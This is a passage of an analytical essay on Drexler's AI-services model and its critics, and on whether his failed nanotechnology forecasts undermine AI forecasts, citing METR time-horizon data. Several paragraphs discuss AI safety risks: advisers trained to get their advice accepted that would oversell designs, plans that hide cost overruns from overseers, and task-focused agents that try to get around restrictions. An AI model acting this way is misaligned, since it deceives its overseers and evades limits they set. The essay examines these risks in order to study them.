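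He also separates learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly and experts intelligent because they can solve hard problems. An expert who could no longer form memories could still solve them. Developers routinely train a system and then release a fixed version that no longer learns. Developers can also pool experience. A million driverless cars gather driving experience a million times as fast as one car, and engineers can test the resulting software before releasing it.

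Translation is Drexler's clearest example of high intelligence without ambitious goals. A superhuman translator would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and understand human motives to translate a novel, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another. Bostrom had argued that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler argues that, if so, very high intelligence can also go with small goals that end when the job is done.

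Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, compares the self-improving agent to the self-replicating nanomachine, and CAIS to the manufacturing system that Drexler came to prefer (*Comments on CAIS*, 2019). In both fields, Drexler replaced one versatile device that could copy or improve itself with many specialised parts. Drexler's argument also has a similar limit in both fields. For AI, it shows that an intelligence explosion could happen without an all-purpose agent, but not that people will choose to do it that way.

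### Planning a city's transport

Suppose a city wants a new transport system. In the picture Drexler rejects, the city gives the whole job to one agent and tells it to cut journey times. The agent surveys residents, designs the network, persuades the council to pay, directs the contractors, runs the trains, and keeps improving its own software. Its goal has no end point, since journeys can always be a little shorter. A larger budget would help it cut them further, and so would a council that never interfered. If the people who set the goal forgot to mention the homes in the way of a new line, they might notice the mistake too late to correct it.

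Drexler describes engineering design in general, but the same structure applies easily to the city. A conversational service asks officials and residents what they want and turns the answers into a specification, with a budget, a maximum walk to a stop and a limit on demolition. Several design services produce rival networks, and simulators score them. Other services look for faults, which is all their developers reward them for. One predicts what people would object to, having learned from news, law, history and fiction. The council then chooses from a handful of designs, after seeing the costs, benefits and risks of each. Further services handle construction, timetables and signals, each with its own budget and deadline, while monitors report problems so that the council can revise the plan. No single agent runs the whole project, although the driverless buses are themselves agents.

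The moment when the council chooses needs care. If developers train an adviser to produce good results, they also train it to get its advice accepted. Say that design A would be worth 100 to the city and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while design B would be worth 80 and has a 90 per cent chance. If a rejected design counts as zero, the expected values are:

A: 0.5 × 100 = 50  
B: 0.9 × 80 = 72

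An adviser trained on results would push B, or exaggerate A's merits to make the council more likely to accept it. Drexler would instead score each design by how valuable it would be if the council accepted it. A then scores 100 and B scores 80 regardless of the council's opinion of them, so the adviser gains nothing by persuasion.

This removes a reason to oversell the plans, but it doesn't make them safe. A design service might finish its work in an hour and still produce a plan that depends on hiding cost overruns from the council for ten years. The critics would have to catch that, so safety depends heavily on their skill and their independence from the designers.

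### Forecast and advice

Drexler says the model is both a description and a recommendation. He holds that developers already produce services through increasingly automated research, and that this can continue up to and beyond human ability. He expects very capable services to arrive before any all-purpose agent, and senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves. He recommends that developers stick to this pattern on purpose, keep the systems that build AI separate from the ones the public uses, and have rival systems check each other. He thinks it fortunate that the safe course is also the natural one, because developers will more readily adopt safety measures that don't slow them down.

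Drexler thinks someone will probably build the dangerous kind of agent "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to create AGI, and he accepts that AI services would make it easier. He hopes that by then other services will be strong enough to contain it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2019 review of the report, imagines these services spotting a rogue agent, planning how to stop it and designing the weapons to do so. This requires the services to arrive before the agent. Drexler expects they will, mainly because he thinks AGI, unlike the services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. But services that can do AI research might make those breakthroughs, and the agent could then follow soon after.

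### Would agents win anyway?

Ngo doubts that work divides as neatly as the model requires. While writing his critique, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how several services would share that impression. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so one system with those faculties might be more efficient than many that each duplicate them. Developers had also found that training a system end to end, from raw input to final result, often worked better than assembling it from parts designed by people. Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

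Drexler answers that a unified agent would need all the same abilities, and that combining them in one system hides the work of developing them without reducing it. He accepts end-to-end training for particular tasks. But he argues that a self-driving car trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, a common sight in playgrounds, so it would do better to draw on a separate model of how people behave. He also could not see what it would mean to train one system on everything. In the 2018 talk, he imagined a single learner that had to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and asked what its reward function could be.

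Language models soon provided an answer for the first two. A model trained to predict the next word in an enormous range of text learns some organic chemistry, some ancient Greek and much else, and developers can then train it further to carry out tasks. Ngo was closer to being right on this point. Drexler later noted that OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out.

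Drexler adapted the model instead of giving it up. He proposed "open agencies", in which language models play different roles, such as planner and critic, within a structure that people can inspect and guide. The roles are specialised, though the language models filling them need not be. This keeps the structure of the transport example but can weaken one of the safeguards. In 2019 Drexler wrote that independent checks depend on diversity among AI systems. If one model designs the network and a copy of it looks for faults, both may miss the same ones.

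People might also want agents whether or not they need them. Ngo describes a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with a single system instructed to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Alexander similarly expects that if an agent acting alone achieves more than a service that hands its plans to a person, somebody will eventually build the agent. He knew that Drexler disagreed but could not understand why.

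In the report, Drexler replies by separating tactics from strategy. Missile defence and high-speed trading reward quick reactions, so he expects people to leave such decisions to machines. Strategies unfold over months or years, which gives people time to choose. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. Powerful people also dislike giving up power. This is convincing for presidents and generals, but much less so for the thousands of middling decisions in an ordinary company, where nobody's status depends on making them and asking a person takes time and money.

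### The risks he accepts

In a section of the report titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler writes that criminals and hostile governments could use the services. Other products would please the people they harm, as some games and news feeds already do, and competition between advisers may reward the most appealing advice instead of the best. A collection of services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. Drexler thinks it would be especially hard to deal with someone deliberately building an adaptable agent with an open-ended goal, such as making money.

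In 2018, Drexler named instability as the greatest threat from AI over the next 10 or 20 years. His examples were AI propaganda that swings elections, an arms race that ends in nuclear war, and a hacking system let loose on the computers everyone depends on. He worried less about whether companies could align their AI with their own aims than about whether those aims were good for everyone else.

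### *AI Prospects*

Drexler discusses these worries about human conflict in much of his recent work, which appears in the online series *AI Prospects*. Several of the essays are about rival states and why they might cooperate. In others he still writes about technology, including how AI could make reliable software cheap, get around apparent obstacles, or store knowledge in a form that people can inspect and update.

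His economic argument is that a vast increase in wealth makes the size of each side's share less important. Drexler assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling is worth the same. If two rivals each own half of today's wealth and AI makes total wealth 1,000 times larger, a side that takes half of the gain improves its welfare by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. Taking 90 per cent of the gain would improve it by about 7.5 units, which is less than 9 per cent more. If total wealth grew by only 10 per cent, taking 90 per cent of the gain instead of half would be worth 74 per cent more. A struggle for the larger share therefore makes much less sense when the gain is huge, especially if the struggle might destroy the gain.

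The calculation doesn't account for the fear that a rival with 90 per cent of the world's wealth could buy a correspondingly large army. Drexler admits that abundance does not solve this. He also proposes that rivals agree on ways to reveal particular facts about their weapons while protecting other secrets, and that they use AI to build defences fast enough and on a large enough scale to make attack pointless. He doesn't expect governments to agree to this now, but he wants analysts to have the plans ready for when the present policy of competition breaks down.

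Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together 27 of these essays. He describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity, and compares the right way to use it to the way institutions run large projects. Planning teams propose, decision-makers choose, operating units carry out limited assignments, and others check the results. Institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon this way even though no single person understands everything involved. Drexler produced the essay in a somewhat similar way. Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, and Drexler steered the revisions and edited the result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took up Drexler's view of AI in his newsletter and told readers who want good outcomes to think about the institutions needed to direct intelligence (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*).

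In the essay, Drexler says that he is weighing options, not making predictions, but he also says that his framework "anticipated this direction" in AI development. He can't consistently claim both. The way AI has developed does little to confirm the essays if they only explore what people could build. Readers may also count what he got wrong if he wants credit for foreseeing that development.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade, takes the first view. In his guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he says Drexler is trying to make readers aware of what they could build, a stage before predicting or recommending anything. He loves the work but warns that it is abstract and dense and avoids some questions. He advises people to read a whole essay before puzzling over its sentences, and then to rework the ideas for themselves. His list of neglected topics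 starts with when people would want agents even if they had powerful alternatives. Ngo and Alexander had pressed Drexler on much the same point in 2019. The list also includes the power of the few companies that can afford very large models, which effects of AI will come first, and how Drexler's future might go badly wrong.

### The model in 2026

Some developments since 2019 fit the model well. In the *Framework* essay, Drexler cites Berkeley researchers who observed in February 2024 that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. He writes that such systems have since become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on particular tasks rather than letting systems pursue their own goals.

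The components fit the 2019 report less well. Drexler had expected specialised systems, each with its own narrow competence, to be general only as a collection. By 2026 individual models are very general, and people use them as agents that work for long periods and choose their own steps. His prediction of narrow systems has therefore proved much less accurate than his claim that nobody needs an all-purpose agent that improves itself in pursuit of an open-ended goal. He can fairly point out that he always had a place for agents with limited tasks, and that a company can still release a fixed version of a model and decide what to use it for, so that claim survives.

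Agents of this kind also show a gap in Drexler's argument that limited tasks don't give a system the dangerous motives of an open-ended agent. He may be right about the motives, but giving a system a limited task doesn't ensure that it will obey other restrictions. A system trained to finish its work may try to get around a restriction that stands in the way, even if it has no long-term goal or drive to survive.

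Drexler counts systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions among the remaining risks, which he regards as problems of engineering and governance. He proposes giving each system limited authority and having other systems monitor it. Companies will be tempted to do the opposite, because an agent becomes more useful with more access and fewer interruptions.

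## Does the nanotechnology record count against AI forecasts?

Drexler's nanotechnology forecasts are a reason to be wary of what he writes about AI. A commenter on Owen Cotton-Barratt's guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, asks why anyone should be interested in Drexler's predictions today. The commenter points out that Drexler came last of the seven in the 1995 forecasting exercise, and had expected a substantial part of the economy to be outside the solar system by 2026. The commenter also complains that Drexler's arguments were "highly persuasive and yet turned out to be badly wrong", and that his reputation among his readers doesn't seem to have suffered.

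The same complaint could count against AI forecasts that have nothing to do with Drexler. He was a careful thinker who worked from accepted physics, the experts who reviewed his case in 2006 did not refute it, and he had an enthusiastic following. Yet forty years after *Engines of Creation*, there is no nanofactory. People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, often have the same advantages. If those advantages did not make Drexler's forecast accurate, they are a poor reason to trust forecasts of transformative AI.

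Some critics go back much further than the 1980s. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, compares today's hopes for artificial general intelligence with those of the alchemists, who also promised endless wealth and life. Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on their search for the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison is a good warning about wishful thinking. But people also wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so the age of a wish is weak evidence of whether a new method will fulfil it.

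### The hypertext forecast

Another commenter defends Drexler by citing a forecast that came true. The commenter says that in 1986, when hardly anyone imagined a global hypertext system (a network of linked documents, like the Web), Drexler predicted that one would be available within a decade.

The wording in *Engines of Creation* is narrower. Drexler wrote that hypertext would probably cost several dollars an hour at first, and that within ten years the price seemed "likely to fall low enough for mass-market use". The Web was spreading fast by 1996, so this was a good forecast. But he also warned that a mature world library might not have time to develop before "the assembler and AI breakthroughs arrive". The Web has since reached billions of people, and there are still no assemblers. In 2006 Drexler was only partly satisfied with the Web, because readers of a disputed document still could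 not easily see the best criticisms of it.

Others had the idea too. *The Curse of Xanadu*, a 1995 magazine article, describes a global hypertext project that Ted Nelson had pursued for more than 30 years. It calls the project the computer industry's longest-running case of "vaporware", a product that its makers announce but never deliver. Someone who judged hypertext by Xanadu in 1990 would have thought hypertext had failed, just before the Web appeared.

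Drexler had good evidence for his ten-year forecast. For several decades, computers had become about ten times cheaper every decade, and the number of public databases had grown from a few dozen in the mid-1960s to a few thousand in the mid-1980s. He only had to assume that these trends would continue. He had no comparable trend for assemblers, since nobody had built even a crude one.

Cotton-Barratt offers a different defence. He writes that if everything Drexler forecast in 1995 happened in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been off by a factor of two, which would be mostly a win. The first commenter is confident that at most one of the forecasts will come true in that time. Cotton-Barratt's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the future may contain, but far too lenient for a government planning its research in 1995, which would have cared a great deal whether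 assemblers were coming in 2026 or 2056.

### A clear vision and a short distance

Cotton-Barratt's defence works better for claims that something can be built than for forecasts of when it will be. Feasibility claims can be right long before anyone acts on them. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world about 19 years before satellites did so.

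*Engines of Creation* is now almost as old as Tsiolkovsky's calculation was in 1944, so the lack of a nanofactory doesn't prove that one is impossible. But Robert Goddard had flown a small liquid-fuelled rocket by 1926, and engineers spent the next 18 years making bigger ones. Nobody has yet built even a small, crude nanofactory that works, which would be the molecular equivalent of Goddard's rocket.

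Readers easily mistake a claim that something is feasible for a prediction of when it will happen. Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), remembers *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers in 30 years and asks what went wrong, although the book's first chapter gives a range of ten to fifty. Robin Hanson thinks Drexler made a similar mistake. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he praises the physics of *Nanosystems* but objects that physical limits are little help in predicting how fast anyone will approach them. Technology could take a few centuries to reach the limits Drexler calculated if it keeps improving at today's rate, or thousands of years if progress slows tenfold.

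*Radical Abundance* nevertheless describes a sudden change, "unfolding at Internet speeds". Hanson finds no argument for this except that a finished nanofactory would work quickly. He says one should not "confuse a clear vision with a short distance". A jet can cross the world in a day, but he points out that this did not mean the first nation with any industry could conquer the world.

At a constant pace, Hanson's estimate of 10 to 30 per cent in 27 years implies these remaining times:

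If 30 per cent took 27 years: 27 × 70/30 = 63 years  
If 10 per cent took 27 years: 27 × 90/10 = 243 years

Counted from 2013, that is 2076 to 2256. Hanson rounds it up to one to three centuries.

The percentages are guesses, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a nanofactory, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If each 27-year period instead brought twice as much progress as the one before, a field that had come 10 per cent of the way would advance another 20 percentage points in the next 27 years and 40 in the 27 after that, and would finish in about 64 years instead of 243. Starting from 30 per cent, it would need only about 29. Hanson had seen no acceleration by 2013. A commenter on his post accepts one or two centuries if human minds do the work, but expects machine intelligence to make it much faster, in which case a forecast of molecular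 manufacturing depends on a forecast of AI.

### Products, customers and measurements

The two fields differ greatly in what they can show for themselves.

| | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working products | No nanofactory, though designed proteins and DNA structures might supply early parts | Many, though none has yet changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| Paying customers | None for a nanofactory | Companies and individuals in huge numbers |
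| Measured progress | No agreed scale | Several scales, all imperfect |
| Funding | Very little aimed at the goal | Enormous, mostly private, much of it aimed at general AI |

Products alone do not show that a field is progressing toward what was forecast. In *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essayist who studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s recalls its promoters' promises. President Clinton spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop, and a 2002 projection put the market above $1 trillion by 2015. The field produced valuable things, including quantum dots for television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. But chemists make these by controlling the conditions in which materials form, not with machines that guide molecules into place. These products are successes under the NNI's broad definition of nanotechnology,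 but they bring a nanofactory little closer.

AI could follow the same pattern, with companies selling excellent tools while the promised transformation never comes. The essayist thinks this would do more damage than it did in nanotechnology. The highest estimate puts federal spending through the NNI at about $45 billion over a quarter of a century, and the government could wait for results. Investors have put at least ten times as much into AI, and they are less patient. Nanotechnology companies could also drop the word "nano" and keep selling screens, while AI companies have built their whole identity on machines that think. This is a good argument about what would happen if the forecasts failed, but it isn't evidence that they will fail.

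The difference in investment also weakens the comparison with Drexler. Hardly any of the NNI's money went to molecular manufacturing, so his forecast failed without anyone seriously trying to fulfil it. AI companies, by contrast, are trying very hard to build what the forecasters describe.

Forecasters can also track the progress of AI models. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

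The measure leaves out a lot, because most of the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for posting the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR has also tried tasks that need more judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the models' results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a system that can't tell which experiment is worth doing will still need people to direct its research.

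The hours are less exact than they look, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Going from one hour to two may be a much larger or smaller improvement than going from ten to twenty. So the trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly at this kind of work, but nobody can use it to work out the year in which AI will transform the economy.

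A measured trend at least lets forecasters find out quickly when they are wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts felt much too conservative. She may have given up on her original guess too soon, since November's figure was 27 hours, although the tasks had changed by then. Drexler had no such feedback, and a reader in 1996 could not have told whether assemblers were ahead of schedule or behind it.

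### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in a 2005 book that "full molecular nanotechnology" would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029, as Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter*. A year later, in praise printed at the front of the new edition of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Kurzweil said he could clearly see the roadmap to fully realising Drexler's idea over the next couple of decades.

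Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology has passed without a nanofactory. His date for AI, 2029, is still three years away, but Jones, who is no admirer of Kurzweil's, says nobody can doubt the huge progress since 2005. If the AI date is off by a few years, Kurzweil will still have been far closer on AI than on molecular manufacturing.

Kurzweil reasoned about nanotechnology and AI in much the same way. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, describes his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress as a whole is exponential. A law that general can't explain why his AI forecast did so much better than his nanotechnology forecast. Differences between the technologies are a better explanation. Computing power got cheaper at a steady exponential rate, and AI developers could use it to train larger models as soon as they could afford it. Cheaper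 computing also helps engineers simulate a molecular machine, but they still have to find a way to build it.

The failure of the nanotechnology forecast also weakens Kurzweil's later forecast that people will merge with their machines by 2045. In his account, tiny robots in the bloodstream would read out the state of a brain so that a computer could run it. Superhuman AI could arrive in 2029, as he predicts, without bringing this part of his forecast any closer.

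### Forecasts that need new machines

Many AI forecasts rely on the same step from intelligence to physical technology. Denain and Ho quote Cotra's view that, a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work, they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". This view assumes that AI systems will improve very quickly once they can do all of AI research, which Denain and Ho find quite plausible. It also assumes that enough brilliant workers could then invent almost anything within a couple of years, and Denain and Ho complain that hardly anyone has tried to check this.

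They propose that researchers choose a technology and define it exactly, state how many AI workers there are and how capable and fast they are, and then estimate how long the work would take. They know of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

A rough calculation shows what such a study would need to find out about molecular manufacturing. Take Hanson's lower figure of 63 years, and suppose that half of that is thinking and design, while the other half is laboratory work. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster but experiments take as long as before, the total is still about 32 years:

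31.5/100 + 31.5 ≈ 32 years

If robots and better planning also make the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls to about three and a half years:

31.5/100 + 31.5/10 ≈ 3.5 years

The even split is only an assumption, but it shows that making the AI cleverer soon stops helping unless experiments speed up too. A clever enough system might need far fewer experiments, and the two sides mainly disagree about whether it would. Jones doubts that AI would help much if the whole approach is mistaken.

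Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AI systems no better than top human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, people would at least know which further abilities the forecast depends on.

The nanotechnology record therefore matters much more for a forecast that AI will remake the physical world within two years than for a forecast that it will do most office work by a certain year. Automating office work doesn't depend on anyone building a nanofactory. Remaking the physical world that quickly may well depend on it, and if so, all the unsolved problems of molecular manufacturing are also problems for the AI forecast.

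### How much one failure can show

Even a spectacular failure is only one case, and its weight as evidence depends on how people chose it. Suppose that persuasive long-range forecasts come true either 60 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, and that a reader thinks both rates equally likely. If the reader picks a forecast at random and finds that it failed, the lower rate becomes twice as likely as the higher one, because 80 per cent of forecasts fail at the lower rate and 40 per cent at the higher. But sceptics picked molecular manufacturing because it had failed, and they could have found a failure at either rate, so their example hardly changes the odds.

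Successes have the same problem. Denain and Ho admit they chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts.

A fairer test uses a complete list of forecasts written down in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 forecasts of technology for the rest of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found that about 45 per cent of them came true, though Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 per cent. This gap is a better reason than Drexler's record to distrust confident AI forecasts, including confident ones that AI will disappoint.

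The 1995 exercise also had a fixed list, and Drexler's last place in it is a good reason to discount any dates he gives. It is a much weaker reason to discount Cotra's forecasts, which concern a different technology and use measurements that Drexler never had. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than about the technology itself. That describes people who simply choose between the nanofactory and the rocket as their model for AI. But whether laboratories can run experiments ten times faster is a practical question, and engineers can start to answer it without agreeing about history.
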